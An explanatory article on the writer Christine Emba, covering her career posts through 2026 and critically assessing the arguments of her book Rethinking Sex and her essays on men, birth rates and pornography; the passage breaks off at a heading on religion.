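# Christine Emba's career and public views

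## Who is Christine Emba, and what posts has she held?

Christine Emba is an American writer on ethics, culture and religion. She became known for her work in the opinion section of The Washington Post, where she was an editor, columnist and member of the editorial board from 2015 to 2024. She then worked briefly at The Atlantic. As of 2026, she is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, and a contributing writer at The New York Times. Her best-known works are the book *Rethinking Sex: A Provocation* (2022), in which she argues that consent alone is too low a standard for sex, and a long 2023 essay on young men. In 2022 she also wrote a column against longtermism, the view that improving the lives of people in the distant future should be one of our main moral concerns today.

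Short biographies of her differ, mostly because organisations wrote them years ago and haven't updated them. Her publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *Christine Emba*, still lists her as a columnist for the Post. The American Institute for Boys and Men, a research group, has her on its board, but its *Christine Emba* still lists her at The Atlantic. The most dependable dates are in the American Enterprise Institute's *Christine Emba*, a staff profile that lists her jobs by year and was updated in June 2026.

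### Education and first jobs

Emba grew up in Virginia and earned a bachelor's degree in public and international affairs at Princeton University. Her 2010 senior thesis, "Financing the United Nations: Withholding, Withdrawal and the U.S.–U.N. Relationship", examined American funding of the UN. The political scientist Helen Milner supervised it. Her studies had no obvious connection to the moral questions that later became her subject.

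Christine Emba's first job was as a strategy analyst at SAP, the German company whose software large firms use to run their accounts, supply chains and payrolls. She worked there from 2010 to 2012. Strategy analysts study markets and competitors to help managers decide where to invest. From 2012 to 2014 she was a deputy editor covering technology and innovation at the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of The Economist's publisher. The unit sells analysis and forecasts to businesses and governments.

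Emba turned to criticism in 2014, when she became the Hilton Kramer Fellow in Criticism at The New Criterion, a conservative monthly review of the arts and intellectual life. Kramer, a former art critic for The New York Times, founded the magazine with Samuel Lipman in 1982. Emba held the fellowship until 2015, the year The Washington Post hired her.

### The Washington Post, 2015 to 2024

Emba held three different jobs in newspaper opinion journalism. Large American newspapers separate opinion from news. The opinion section publishes argued pieces under their writers' names and has its own editors, who do not direct the paper's news reporting.

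An opinion editor chooses, commissions and improves other people's arguments. This can be a full-time job at the Post. Ahmed (2021) reported in *McDonald joins the Washington Post's op-ed editing team* that the paper had hired a former books editor to do this work. (An op-ed is a signed opinion article.) A columnist writes regularly under her own name and is responsible for her own arguments.

Members of the Washington Post's editorial board write its unsigned editorials, which state the paper's own position. Emefa Agawu, for example, joined the board in 2020 to "write editorials on social policy", according to Ahmed (2020), in *Washington Post appoints Agawu to editorial board*. Emba's signed columns are good evidence of her views, while an unsigned editorial from her time on the board is evidence of the Post's position. She may have written it, argued against it or had no part in it.

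AEI lists all three jobs in a single entry covering 2015 to 2024, so it doesn't show when she held each one. Editing was part of her work from early on, so accounts that have her joining in 2015 as a columnist are too simple. An undated Common Dreams author page, *Christine Emba*, describes her as "the editor of In Theory," evidently a Post venture devoted to ideas, and says she also "writes about ideas" for the Post's opinion section. The page most likely dates from her first years at the paper, because her later biographies don't mention In Theory.

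Emba was writing columns by the autumn of 2017. The Indian broadcaster NDTV republished two of them, which its *Christine Emba, The Washington Post* dates to 24 October and 28 November of that year. The second, "Let's Rethink Sex", appeared more than four years before her book with nearly the same title. The Online News Association's *Christine Emba on masculinity*, an entry in its 2024 journalism awards, credits her with writing a column for more than five years, which fits a start in about 2017.

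She continued to edit after the column began. In September 2021, *Christine Emba* in Comment, a magazine she contributes to, still listed her as "opinion columnist and editor" and did not mention the editorial board. Big Think's *Christine Emba*, a biography written after *Rethinking Sex* came out in March 2022, does mention the board. She therefore probably joined it between late 2021 and the end of 2023, though the Comment biography may have left out a title she already held.

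### The Atlantic and the American Enterprise Institute

On 3 January 2024 The Atlantic (2024) announced that Emba would join the magazine as a staff writer, along with the essayist Thomas Chatterton Williams. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor in chief, told his staff that she had written "memorably about relationships, masculinity, sex, race, wealth, and much more". When she left the Post, she was both a columnist and a member of the editorial board, according to his note, which appears in Editor & Publisher's *The Atlantic Announces Christine Emba and Thomas Chatterton Williams as Staff Writers*.

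Emba stayed at The Atlantic only briefly. AEI lists her time there as "2024", and her next journalism job, at The New York Times, began in 2025.

Emba is now a senior fellow at AEI, a right-leaning research organisation whose scholars study and publicly debate policy. Its founders set it up in 1938 to help Americans understand the benefits of "free, competitive enterprise", a phrase quoted in HeinOnline's *American Enterprise Institute*. It is still best known for its work on economics and foreign policy, but Emba works on other subjects, which the American Enterprise Institute lists as gender and sexuality, feminism, masculinity, youth culture and social norms. The fellowship supports this work and gives her a research assistant, without a newspaper's regular deadlines.

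The month Emba joined AEI is uncertain. Her AEI profile gives start dates for all her other listed jobs but not for this one. The institute's website files her portrait under March 2025, which is consistent with her joining in early 2025 but doesn't prove it.

Her reasons for moving are no clearer. In his note welcoming her from the Post, Goldberg did not say why she left, and AEI does not say why she left The Atlantic. She began writing for the opinion section of The New York Times at about the same time as she joined AEI, so her job record does not support the idea that she moved to a conservative institute because she was at odds with liberal newsrooms.

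### Other posts in 2026

Emba holds several part-time positions alongside the one at AEI. The most visible is at The New York Times, where she has been a contributing Opinion writer since 2025. Contributing writers are not on staff but have a standing arrangement with the paper, so the label "guest columnist", which some biographies use, understates her connection to it. On 8 October 2026 the Times published her essay "The Cornell Case Exposes What We Can't Say", about a case at Cornell University and public ideas of consent.

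One of Emba's two university affiliations is with Johns Hopkins University, where she has been a visiting fellow since 2024 in the Center for Economy and Society at the Stavros Niarchos Foundation (SNF) Agora Institute. The institute works on democracy and civic life. Its 2026–27 visiting fellows are journalists, artists, scholars, media producers and policy leaders, according to the R Street Institute's *R Street Executive Director Erica Schoder Named 2026–2027 SNF Agora Visiting Fellow*.

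The second affiliation was for one term. Georgetown University's *Christine Emba* lists her as a senior fellow for spring 2026 at its Initiative on Catholic Social Thought and Public Life, which brings Catholic teaching about society into public debate. Emba is a convert to Catholicism, and this is her only university post directly related to her religion.

Her connection with Comment, a magazine of Christian thought published by the Canadian think tank Cardus, goes back further than any of these. She was a contributing editor there by September 2021 and still is. Cardus' *Christine Emba* also lists her as a senior fellow on the magazine's advisory side, a title missing from her AEI and Georgetown biographies.

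She is also editor-at-large at Wisdom of Crowds, which Shadi Hamid and Damir Marusic founded as an "ideas collective and debate platform". It publishes podcasts and essays, and its stated aim is to understand why people believe what they believe, including people the reader may think are bad. Marusic was her colleague at the Post, which hired him as an opinion editor in December 2022 (Ahmed, 2022, *WaPo Opinion makes three editorial hires*), about a year before she left.

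Emba also sits on the board of the American Institute for Boys and Men, a research organisation that the writer Richard Reeves founded to study the problems of boys and men in education, work and health. The essay that won her main journalism prize was on the same subject.

### Honours

The National Press Club, an association of journalists in Washington, gave Emba its Nell Minow Award for Cultural Criticism in 2024 for a single piece, "Men are lost. Here's a map out of the wilderness", which the Post had published in 2023. The $1,000 award, named after a film critic who belongs to the club, recognises original criticism of "the state of society" or commentary on human experience, on subjects from the arts to politics and identity (National Press Club, *Nell Minow Award for Cultural Criticism*). The club announced the prize on 28 June 2024 and listed it under the Post's name (National Press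 Club, *New York Times, Wall Street Journal, National Public Radio win awards*, 2024), although Emba had left the paper about half a year earlier.

The Online News Association also made the essay a finalist in 2024 in a category for reporting on race, ethnicity, gender and identity by large newsrooms. The Scripps journalism awards featured it under opinion writing, and Ross, in *Men are lost. Here's a map out of the wilderness*, puts its audience at more than a million readers. It was the Post opinion section's top story of 2023 by engagement, brought in thousands of responses and, according to the Online News Association, led hundreds of people to subscribe. Newspapers usually supply such figures themselves when they enter a contest, and they pick the flattering ones. The entry also quotes Reeves, who called the essay "landmark". He is a serious researcher on the subject, but he also founded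 the institute on whose board Emba sits.

In 2022 the British magazine Prospect included her in its annual list of the world's top 50 thinkers, according to her biographies at Georgetown University and Cardus. *The world's top thinkers 2022* (McAllister, Collins and colleagues, 2022) described the people on the list as intellectuals with "the most exciting and potentially game-changing ideas in their fields". They included war analysts, climate scientists and philosophers of sex and gender.

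Prospect's staff chose the 50, and the magazine then invited its readers to vote. The philosopher Kathleen Stock won by a wide margin, according to Prospect's *World's Top Thinkers 2022* (2022). The list therefore reflects one magazine's judgement of who was worth arguing over that summer. Emba's place on it came a few months after *Rethinking Sex* was published, when reviewers in Britain and the United States were arguing over the book.

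## What does Rethinking Sex argue, and does the argument hold up?

Sentinel, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published *Rethinking Sex: A Provocation* on 22 March 2022. Five days earlier, The Washington Post, where Emba was then a columnist, ran an essay with excerpts from the book, titled "Consent is not enough. We need a new sexual ethic". Emba argues that young, educated Americans have kept only one ethical standard for sex, consent, and that they need another as well.

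### The argument

Emba takes it for granted that sex without consent is always wrong. In the book, she calls consent "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by Front Porch Republic.

Emba then observes that plenty of consensual sex leaves people unhappy or hurt. "A lot of us are having a lot of bad sex," she writes, in a passage Louise Perry quotes in her New Statesman interview with Emba. One young woman described having sex she didn't want because she felt she had to be "polite", according to Susanna Schrobsdorff's review in Time. Another, a stranger at a Washington party, told Emba that the man she was seeing choked her during sex. She disliked it, didn't know how to tell him, and wanted to know whether Emba thought it was OK.

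People in this position tend to blame themselves, since agreement is supposed to make sex good. Emba calls their state "hedonic dysphoria", a term she borrows from Robin West, a law professor at Georgetown, for the confusion of finding that something you agreed to, and expected to enjoy, feels bad.

Emba concludes that consent can't be the only rule. In a passage quoted by Magzter's *What Women Want*, a review of the book, she writes that someone may agree "affirmatively, even enthusiastically" to sex that is still ethically wrong. She wants to add the rule of "willing the good of the other", which is how the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, drawing on Aristotle, described love. It means wanting what is good for the other person and acting on it. In the Post essay, she explained it as caring enough about someone to consider how your actions would affect them, and holding back if the effect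 would be bad. Under this rule, people should sometimes turn down sex that both of them want.

Suppose a man knows that an old friend has long hoped for a relationship with him. He doesn't want one and has never pretended to. She suggests that they spend the night together. Both are sober and neither is under pressure, so by the standard of consent alone he may say yes. By Emba's standard, he first has to think about how she will feel afterwards, and he should say no if he expects her to take the night as the start of a relationship.

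### How sex became casual

Much of the book is about why people came to expect so little of each other. Emba told Perry that modern culture believes both that "sex means nothing" and that "sex means everything". Popular writing compares sex to skiing or making a sandwich, a pastime that people get better at with practice. Yet people look down on adults who have never had sex. Emba thinks the comparison with skiing is false. She argues that sex involves the whole person and that there is therefore no such thing as casual sex.

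She blames dating apps for making the false belief easier to live by. People who meet on an app usually have no friends in common, so one can treat the other badly without social consequences, and both can always swipe to find someone else. Users also learn to market themselves like products. In an interview around the time of publication, Emba extended the point to consent, which she compared to a contract between two traders who each want the best deal.

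Emba argues that once fast internet connections made pornography easy to watch, it taught younger adults to regard practices such as choking as normal, and that women bear most of the resulting pain. She concludes, in the words of one chapter title, that "Some Desires Are Worse Than Others". On a podcast from the Catholic magazine Commonweal, she said people have "a moral responsibility to consider" where their desires are taking them.

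### What the evidence can show

Emba's evidence comes mostly from conversations. She heard stories from friends over brunch, at the office and at parties, and she interviewed college students and young adults. According to the Civitas Institute at the University of Texas, which hosted a talk by her, she also draws on sociological studies and examples from her own life. Perry, Schrobsdorff and other reviewers describe the interviews without saying how many there were. Emba says she is writing about "educated, young, forward-thinking" people in her "social milieu".

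The people in Emba's book weren't chosen to represent a population. Some approached her, including a woman at a party who had heard that she was writing a book about sex. An author known to be collecting unhappy stories will hear a lot of them. In the Washington Examiner's *A Fairer Sex?*, Katherine Dee, a writer on internet culture, usefully advises readers to ask "Which campuses? Which students?" when an article announces that some new sexual practice is sweeping college campuses.

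Survey data support Emba's argument only a little. Schrobsdorff cites a 2020 Pew Research Center report in which most single Americans who were looking for sex or a relationship said they were dissatisfied with their dating lives. That fits Emba's picture, but they could also be dissatisfied because they can't find anyone to date. Emba acknowledges that Americans are having sex less often than they used to, which complicates her argument about the harm that easy sex does.

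The interviews do show that some people agree to sex, dislike it and don't know whether they are entitled to complain. A few such cases are enough to show that consent doesn't guarantee that sex is good, but Emba would need far better data to show that the problem is typical of a generation, or that apps and pornography caused it.

### From unhappy to wrong

Feeling bad after something doesn't show that anybody did wrong. A man may be miserable for months after an honest break-up, even if the woman who left him behaved well. Emba needs a further premise about what people owe each other before she can get from "this made her unhappy" to "he should not have done it".

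Emba's premise is that it is wrong to have sex for your own pleasure when you have good reason to think the other person will suffer for it, even if that person agrees. Most people accept something like this in other parts of life. Someone who lends a gambling addict money for the casino can't excuse himself by pointing out that the addict asked for it. The premise explains what is wrong with accepting the old friend's offer, and it doesn't depend on any religious belief.

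Emba's premise about harm gives her no grounds to criticise two people who both want one night together and feel fine afterwards. She grants that such people exist: "plenty of people have casual sex without giving it much thought". To criticise them, she needs her other premise, about dignity. She argues that sex "implicates the human person" and that people with intrinsic dignity are not objects for someone else's use. On this view, using a person would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it, and unhappiness is only a symptom of that wrong.

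Even if using people is wrong, it doesn't follow that casual sex always involves using someone. Two near-strangers can be honest and kind to each other for a night, and a husband can treat his wife as a convenience even in a long marriage. Emba connects the two by arguing that body and mind are not separate, so what people do with their bodies affects how they feel. That is a good reason to reject the comparison with skiing, but it doesn't show that a brief encounter has to degrade anyone. Her case against careless sex is sound, but her reasons don't fully support the claim that no sex can be casual.

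Another difficulty is who decides what is good for whom. The old friend may know how things stand and prefer one night to nothing. If the man refuses for her own good, he overrules her judgement about her own life. The Institute for Family Studies' *Can We Create a Healthier Sexual Culture* summarises Emba's partial answer, which is that our desires are not truly our own and that what we think we want is very different from what we actually want. But if the woman can be wrong about what she wants, the man can be wrong about it too, and he has less to go on. The rule works best when he knows something definite that she doesn't, or when he has caught himself hoping that she won't ask.

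### Would a better kind of consent do the same work?

Many feminists would say that Emba's examples show the need for more consent. Perry traces the idea of "enthusiastic consent" to a 1991 campaign at an American liberal-arts college. The campaign replaced "no means no" with "yes means yes", a standard under which silence does not count as agreement.

This is a strong reply to Emba's best-known story. The woman at the party never said no to the choking, which Perry counts as legal consent. But in Perry's telling she quietly put up with it, and nothing in the story suggests that the man asked. By the standard of "yes means yes", he had no consent. The story shows that a thin idea of consent is inadequate, which supporters of the thicker idea already believe. The woman who had sex out of politeness is a similar case, since she wasn't enthusiastic.

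Emba objects that under a stricter test of consent, the aim is still to "Get the Sex from someone else" without committing a violation, and an ambitious person will treat enthusiasm as one more box to tick. She argued in the Post essay that people keep adding conditions to consent because they have no other way to call something wrong. If an encounter troubles them, they look for a problem with the consent, such as a yes that wasn't spoken aloud or wasn't eager enough. The Harvard student Sperling-Milner (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *The Cornell Case Shows Gen Z Is Moving Away From an Ethics*.

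Emba has said that Katherine Angel's *Tomorrow Sex Will Be Good Again* informed her thinking. Like Emba, Angel doubts that consent can solve so much. She describes "consent culture" as a widespread rhetoric in which consent is the way to cure everything wrong with sex, according to the New Statesman (2021). Emba adds that this rhetoric makes women responsible for knowing what they want at every moment and saying so clearly, though people's feelings change and they often don't know what they want.

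In the weekend example, if consent has to be informed, the man must tell his friend that he doesn't want a relationship. If he does and she still says yes, a defender of informed consent will say that he has done his duty. Emba could still say that he should go home if he thinks she is deceiving herself. So "willing the good of the other" adds a requirement that no version of consent contains, but it does so in fewer cases than her stories suggest, because better consent would have dealt with most of the other cases.

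Some reviewers doubt that people actually hold the view Emba argues against. The publisher's description promises an attack on "today's consent-only sexual code", and Traldi, in *Not Enough Sexual Provocation*, answers that no such code exists. He found the book engaging and often convincing, but thought it was closer to what most people already think than to a challenge. Ben Clarke, a professor of English, makes the same complaint in the Chicago Review of Books (2022), arguing that few people assume all consensual sex is good sex. In support of their point, Schrobsdorff reports that a conference of sex researchers and advocates held a session in early 2022 on why some apparently consensual encounters leave people feeling that something wrong has happened.

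They are right about what people believe when asked, but Emba's claim is about what people feel able to say. The woman at the party is decent evidence for that claim, because she suspected that something was wrong and went to a stranger for permission to think so.

### Whose freedom, and whose good?

In her New York Times column, which also ran in the Star Tribune as *Is sex still necessary?* (2022), Michelle Goldberg called the book "bold and compelling even when I disagreed with it". She accepted Emba's diagnosis. Heterosexual dating seemed to her like "an emotional meat grinder" that more elaborate rituals of consent would not fix. But she disliked Emba's nostalgia. Emba writes that sex seems less pleasant now than it did "before", when people held a little back, and Goldberg asks, "Before when? And for whom?" Goldberg grants that the pressure to be adventurous can feel coercive today,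 but writes that in the "not-so-recent past" the pressure on people who didn't conform sexually was "even more oppressive".

Schrobsdorff also argues that in some passages Emba seems to miss the days when society restrained sex, without acknowledging that women and people of colour usually suffered most from the policing. Even so, Schrobsdorff thinks a plea to treat partners as human beings "might be more progressive than it seems".

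Jennifer Martin, reviewing the book for the progressive Christian magazine Sojourners, liked its ethic of mutual goodwill but accused Emba of repeating old gender roles and of "attaching the values of purity to our sexual encounters". The charge about purity is only half fair. Emba, who grew up evangelical, says that purity culture also harms people, by telling them not to think about sex until the wedding and then promising that it will be perfect. Martin has a stronger case on gender, since Emba does hold that men and women tend to bring different desires and risks to sex, though Emba leaves open whether society or biology is responsible.

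Conservative Christians were more interested in Martin than in this disagreement. In *No 'Vanilla Sex' Says Sojourners*, Walton (2022) presented Martin's defence of consensual casual sex as proof that the magazine had abandoned its evangelical roots. WORLD Opinions' *Running Towards Gomorrah* (2022) made a similar argument.

Goldberg's most serious objection is to the new rule itself, that people should will the good of the other. She writes that many heterosexual women are already too willing to put a partner's interests ahead of their own. The woman who let a man choke her surely thought she was doing something good for him, and this advice could make her position worse.

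Emba could reply that what a man wants is not the same as what is good for him, and that hurting someone without knowing it is hardly good for him. The rule also applies to him, and he is the one breaking it. Her test is the question "Did I do something good here—not just for myself but for my partner?", which includes the good of the person asking. But these replies work only if both people follow the rule. If a woman follows it and the man doesn't, she will be the one who gives way. Consent has its limits, but it at least lets her protect herself without his cooperation.

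### Who is missing

Emba says in the opening pages that she is concerned with "cisgender heterosexuality", meaning straight people who are not transgender. Martin objected to this focus, as did Anna Iovine in Mashable. Iovine, who is bisexual, wrote that the book leaves out "a significant chunk of my experiences". *Remoralizing Sex*, a review on a Christian socialist website, argues that the "persistent avoidance of queer experience and theory" undermines her whole attempt at a new ethic.

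Emba was entitled to focus on straight people and was open about doing so, but leaving out gay men and lesbians weakens her argument by removing an obvious test of it. If they are just as unhappy with casual sex, the differences between men and women can't be the main explanation, and if they are happier with it, something other than casual sex must be making straight people miserable. Clarke also points out that people who practise kink have long discussed consent in detail, but Emba describes them from pornography and popular culture without interviewing any.

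Clarke credits Emba with asking many of the right questions but is harshest about her solutions. He argues that if the widespread problem is loneliness and too little sex, a revival of "prudence, temperance, even chastity" won't solve it. This is a little hard on her, since the book does cover adults who have never had sex and men who can't find partners. In interviews she has also explained the decline in sex differently, saying that some young people may be avoiding a sexual culture they dislike. She considers this better than rushing into it, though she agrees that it is a loss if they never form relationships. She was also encouraged that some people were giving up dating apps and asking friends to introduce them to someone.

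Those are small remedies for a problem Emba attributes largely to the market. Clarke thinks Emba's remarks on capitalism are the most promising part of the book and wishes she had developed them. Emba has not been defensive about any of this, and told Perry, "I'm perfectly happy to be told that I'm wrong."

### The Cornell essay of 2026

On 8 October 2026 Emba returned to the subject in The New York Times with "The Cornell Case Exposes What We Can't Say", about a lawsuit over an alleged rape at a fraternity party. The lawsuit refers to the woman as Jane Doe. Prosecutors had brought no charges. According to Sperling-Milner, the county's district attorney said the woman's first statement to police appeared to describe an encounter that was "voluntary, conscious, and consensual".

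The essay's title recalls Emba's complaint in *Rethinking Sex* (2022) that people lack words for sexual wrongs other than the absence of consent. The book's stories are about private disappointments that nobody took to the police. But at Cornell the choice of words has legal consequences, because calling an encounter rape means accusing someone of a crime.

Jane Doe's case is a risky example for Emba's argument because consent is in dispute. If Doe did not consent, the old rule requiring consent already condemns what happened, and discussing dignity could make an alleged crime sound like bad manners. Emba's additional rule matters only if Doe did consent, and the public doesn't know whether she did.

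Sperling-Milner applied the 2022 argument to the case in The Harvard Crimson on 7 October, a day before Emba's essay appeared. She would call the encounter wrong whether or not the woman consented, because the men did not respect her dignity. She also insists that colleges and courts should not punish people for failing this higher standard, since the law needs objective rules. Her evidence that a whole generation is moving beyond consent is thin, consisting of a handful of student articles that use words like "commodities" and "dehumanizing".

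Two days earlier, Spiers (2026) had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in *My Rape, the Cornell Case*, published in The Nation. Writing as someone who had been raped, she called for better teaching about how consent works. Both articles came out too early to be replies to Emba, but they illustrate the choice Emba has described since 2022, between improving consent and adding something to it.

Two weeks after Emba wrote, the law professor Gruber (2026) criticized the campaign to broaden New York's sex-crime law in her paper *Cornell and Criminalization*. She argues that consent naturally shifts during an encounter, while criminal law needs fixed boundaries, and that a law that tries to follow every shift may damage the sexual freedom it is meant to protect. This partly supports Emba's view that much sexual wrongdoing has to be left to conscience, because the courts can't address it without doing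 harm of their own.

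## What has she argued about men, family, religion and public morals?

Emba began working out the themes of *Rethinking Sex* in two 2017 columns for The Washington Post. The first, on what casual sex has done to courtship, appeared shortly before the #MeToo movement took off that October and many women began publicly describing sexual harassment and assault. In the second, published at the movement's height, she argued that consent is not enough.

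### Cheap sex

In the first column, which NDTV republished as *In Modern Mating, Sex Isn't The Only Thing That's Cheap*, Emba discussed *Cheap Sex*, a book by Mark Regnerus, a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin. Regnerus treats courtship as a market in which women control the supply of sex and men offer commitment, fidelity and resources in exchange. He argues that men now have to offer less because contraception has made sex less risky, online dating has made it easier to find, and pornography provides a substitute. In his account, men therefore have less reason to become good husbands, and couples settle down later.

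Emba thought this was open to question, but she asked readers to hear Regnerus out because "how things should be often has little bearing on how things are". As evidence that the delay doesn't suit women, she cited a 70 percent rise in births from assisted reproduction between 2000 and 2013. That is weak evidence, since fertility treatment also improved in those years and many women postpone children for reasons of their own. Her openness to a theory that puts a price on sex is also a little odd, given that she later complained that dating apps teach people to market themselves. She seems to have accepted the theory as a description but disliked what it described.

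Hugh Hefner, the founder of Playboy, had died the week before, and many eulogists were praising him as a liberator. Emba asked whether sexual liberation had also made it easier for some people to prey on others.

In "Let's Rethink Sex", published on 27 November, Emba wrote that Americans assume "there's some baseline amount of sex that we should be getting" (quoted in Hot Air's *It's come to this*, 2017). She argued that people who believe this will resent any limit on their desires except consent. Her example was the comedian Louis C.K., who in her telling thought he could masturbate in front of women as long as he "asked first" and they didn't say no. She proposed bringing back "prudence, temperance, respect and even love".

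A conservative writer at Hot Air accused Emba of confusing a request for a date with harassment. She did discuss clumsy advances and assault together, but she claimed that they share a cause, which doesn't make them equally bad. The Washington Examiner's *Washington Post: Conservatives Are Right About Sex* raised the harder question of how anyone could restore temperance in circles where nobody may even discourage sex outside marriage. Emba had already conceded that the old rule was unlikely to return, and in *Rethinking Sex* she tried to find a standard that didn't depend on it.

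### What is going wrong for men

While researching the book, Emba noticed that many men were struggling too. The Post published her long essay about them, "Men are lost. Here's a map out of the wilderness", on 10 July 2023. She argued that men have lost an old script for how to live and that nobody respectable has offered them a new one. She wrote that young men were "trying on new identities, many of them ugly" (quoted in Christianity Today's *Young Men Need a Model Not an ‘Übermensch’*, 2023).

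Emba drew on statistics, expert opinion and interviews with young men. She went over the main figures again with the radio reporter Billingham (2026) in *Mind the Gap*. Men account for almost three in four "deaths of despair", meaning deaths from suicide, drugs or alcohol, and for more than 70 percent of the decline in American college enrolment. Nearly half of women say they earn at least as much as their husband or partner, compared with fewer than 4 percent in 1960. Many of the working-class jobs that once gave young men a place in the economy have gone.

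Not all of these figures show that men are doing worse. The change in earnings is largely good news about women, as Emba readily agrees. Men have killed themselves far more often than women for many decades, so the high male share of suicides doesn't by itself show that something has recently gone wrong. The enrolment figure is better evidence because it measures a change. Emba supported the claim that men's romantic prospects are shrinking with what she called a study in Psychology Today, which is a popular magazine and not a research journal.

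Emba's reporting is more persuasive on men's confusion. The men around her didn't know whether they should still ask women out, or whether anyone still wanted them to provide or protect. Some sought advice from the psychologist Jordan Peterson or, worse in her view, Andrew Tate, a former kickboxer with a huge online following. Big Think's *The masculinity crisis, explained* summarises her view that such influencers win men over with sympathy and simple advice about life, then drift into misogyny, which leaves their followers more isolated.

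### Why the left had no answer, and what hers is

Emba blamed progressives for leaving this audience to the right. In her account, many of them feared that attention to men's troubles would come at women's expense. They also distrusted talk of natural differences between the sexes, which people have often used to keep women down. When they did describe a better kind of man, he tended to be sensitive and quiet, like a stereotypical woman.

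Emba wanted a masculinity that is distinct from femininity but doesn't rank above it. She argued that the old roles of protector, provider and father still appeal to many men, so reformers should build on them and treat a man's strength as something to use for other people.

The response to the essay suggests that her complaint about the left was somewhat too broad, since many people on the left were evidently ready to hear her argument. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called the essay "heroic", and the liberal columnist Jonathan Chait praised it as "a masterful synthesis", according to the Online News Association.

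Billingham challenged Emba by asking why we don't just tell people to be good. Emba agrees that this is the ideal, and that women can be courageous and men nurturing, but she thinks the advice is too vague for a young man who is still working out who he is. "Representation matters", she said, and it matters for men too. In a follow-up essay, she wrote that boys are asking for "a concrete rubric for how to be a man".

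This is a sensible point about how people learn, and it doesn't depend on a theory of what men essentially are. If a boy learns patience more easily from a patient man, he needs such men in his life more than he needs a definition of masculinity. Matthew Loftus, a doctor and missionary in Kenya, came close to this view in his Christianity Today article. He agreed with Emba that telling men their manhood means nothing will discourage them, and he proposed that families invite young men into their homes, where they could learn by watching.

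The sociologist Tristan Bridges disagreed with her more deeply at a Stanford panel in October 2024, according to *Crises are also catalysts*, from the university's Clayman Institute for gender research. Bridges argued that talk of a "crisis" assumes masculinity was once stable, although people have been announcing its crisis for a very long time. He said men's privilege has now become visible to the men who have it, and this feels like a loss. He also objected to tying manhood to wages, because boys already fear they can't live up to that ideal.

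His point about wages is the most damaging to Emba's argument, because her own account of the economy supports it. At the same panel she said that working-class men, especially Black men and other men of colour, had lost their advantage in the labour market because of the loss of industry. If steady jobs are disappearing, expecting men to be providers will shame the men she wants to help.

Another panellist, Taveeshi Gupta, offered Emba a partial solution. Gupta directs research at Equimundo, an organisation that works with men and boys on gender equality. She reported that men who hold to traditional masculinity often have a sense of purpose, which helps explain why they are slow to give it up. But she also described men of colour in the United States who share paid work and childcare flexibly with their partners. If "providing" includes what those fathers do, Emba can keep the word without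 requiring men to have a high income.

Emba has become more modest about solutions. She told Billingham in 2026 that a solution to the trouble between the sexes "is not obvious or clear". Her main advice was to spend less time with online content that makes men and women afraid of each other and to practise awkward conversations in person. She also said that men feel worse off, but that "feelings aren't facts" and it isn't necessarily up to women to make them feel better.

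### Why people have fewer children

Emba wrote about falling birth rates in "The Real Reason People Aren't Having Kids", published in The Atlantic in 2024. American women had 3.6 children on average in 1960, she wrote, and the rate has since dropped to about 1.6. Most proposed remedies involve giving parents more money. She doubted that this would work. Her main example, in a passage Renn quotes in *Why People Aren’t Having Kids*, was South Korea, which had spent more than $200 billion over 16 years to raise its birth rate. The rate there kept falling and is among the lowest in the world.

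Emba's own explanation was that many young adults hesitate to have children because they lack a sense of meaning in their own lives, which subsidies can't provide. In a Big Think video, she spoke of "a sense of fatalism" among people who worry that it would be wrong to have a child at all.

South Korea's experience shows that heavy spending can fail to raise birth rates, but not why it failed. The spending comes to roughly $30,000 for each child born in those years, far less than it costs to raise one, and Korean parents also face long working hours and heavy bills for private tutoring. Starting from 1960 also favors Emba's argument, because that year fell in the baby boom, and the American rate had already dropped to about 1.7 by the mid-1970s. Religious Americans have more children than secular ones, which fits her idea, but they also tend to marry younger. Her explanation is plausible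 for some people, but nobody has a good way to measure how many.

In a New York Times essay on why young adults aren't dating, Emba wrote that if trends continue, a third of Americans now in their twenties will never marry, which will add to already acute loneliness. When Billingham asked whether she thought marriage was the cure, Emba said, "Not at all." She thinks plenty of married people are lonely and that Western societies put too much weight on the small nuclear family. But she also thinks marriage tends to keep people in contact with others, and she sees its decline mainly as a sign that people are finding it hard to connect.

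Emba takes the same view of teenagers who have less sex than their parents did. She worries that they aren't learning how to talk to each other, while policymakers may worry about the next generation of workers.

### Pornography

In the spring of 2025 Emba published "The Delusion of Porn's Harmlessness" in The New York Times. According to Stonestreet and Morris, in *Can We Be Liberated from Sexual “Freedom”?*, she argued that pornography does harm even when everyone involved has consented. In the essay she extends the case she made in *Rethinking Sex* and repeats her complaint about the left and masculinity. Progressives won't criticise pornography, she wrote, out of "a dread of seeming prudish, boring, uncool". That leaves criticism to religious and right-wing people, whom others dismiss because of their religion and politics. Nathanael Blake, a conservative scholar, quotes the passage in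 The Federalist's *The Left Can’t Admit The Sexual Revolution Was Harmful* (2025).

Emba called the spread of pornography a "quiet catastrophe" in a podcast interview with the evangelical writer Russell Moore. Moore introduces the interview in *Christine Emba on the Fantasy of Porn's Harmlessness* (2025), and Christianity Today's *What Porn Does to Us* (2025) is a condensed text of it. She argued that people learn what to want, and that what they do or watch often enough starts to seem normal. She said they first see pornography at 13 to 15 on average, and that much of it is violent. She also described a lonely student who watched so much pornography that he couldn't feel attracted to a woman he liked. He gave it up, and he is now married with a child on the way.

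Emba also cited research in which young men who watch violent pornography are less likely to help a woman in trouble and more likely to blame rape victims. This may not show what pornography does to them, since callous men may be more likely to seek out violent material. She admits that clear studies are hard to find, because porn companies want to prove that pornography is fine and religious organisations want to prove that it is bad. Her stories make the harm believable in individual cases, but her evidence is too weak to show that the rise of unexpected choking is "definitely coming from pornography", as she says.

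She has grown more willing to use the law to restrict porn. In 2022 she thought conversation would achieve more than a ban, according to National Catholic Register's *Christine Emba's Socratic Sex Talk*. By 2025 she was defending laws that make porn sites check their users' ages. She granted that some teenagers will get round the checks, but argued that others won't bother and that "the law is a teacher". An age limit leaves adults free to watch, so she hasn't reversed her earlier view, but it gives the state a larger part in shaping morals.

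Moore also asked her about sexual images of children that AI can generate without abusing a real child, which some people will call a victimless crime. Emba replied, "You can train your attraction", and said she was very uncomfortable with letting people train themselves to desire children as long as they go no further. Her objection here is to the kind of person the viewer is becoming, and doesn't rely on consent or on harm to the person in the picture.

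### Where religion comes in

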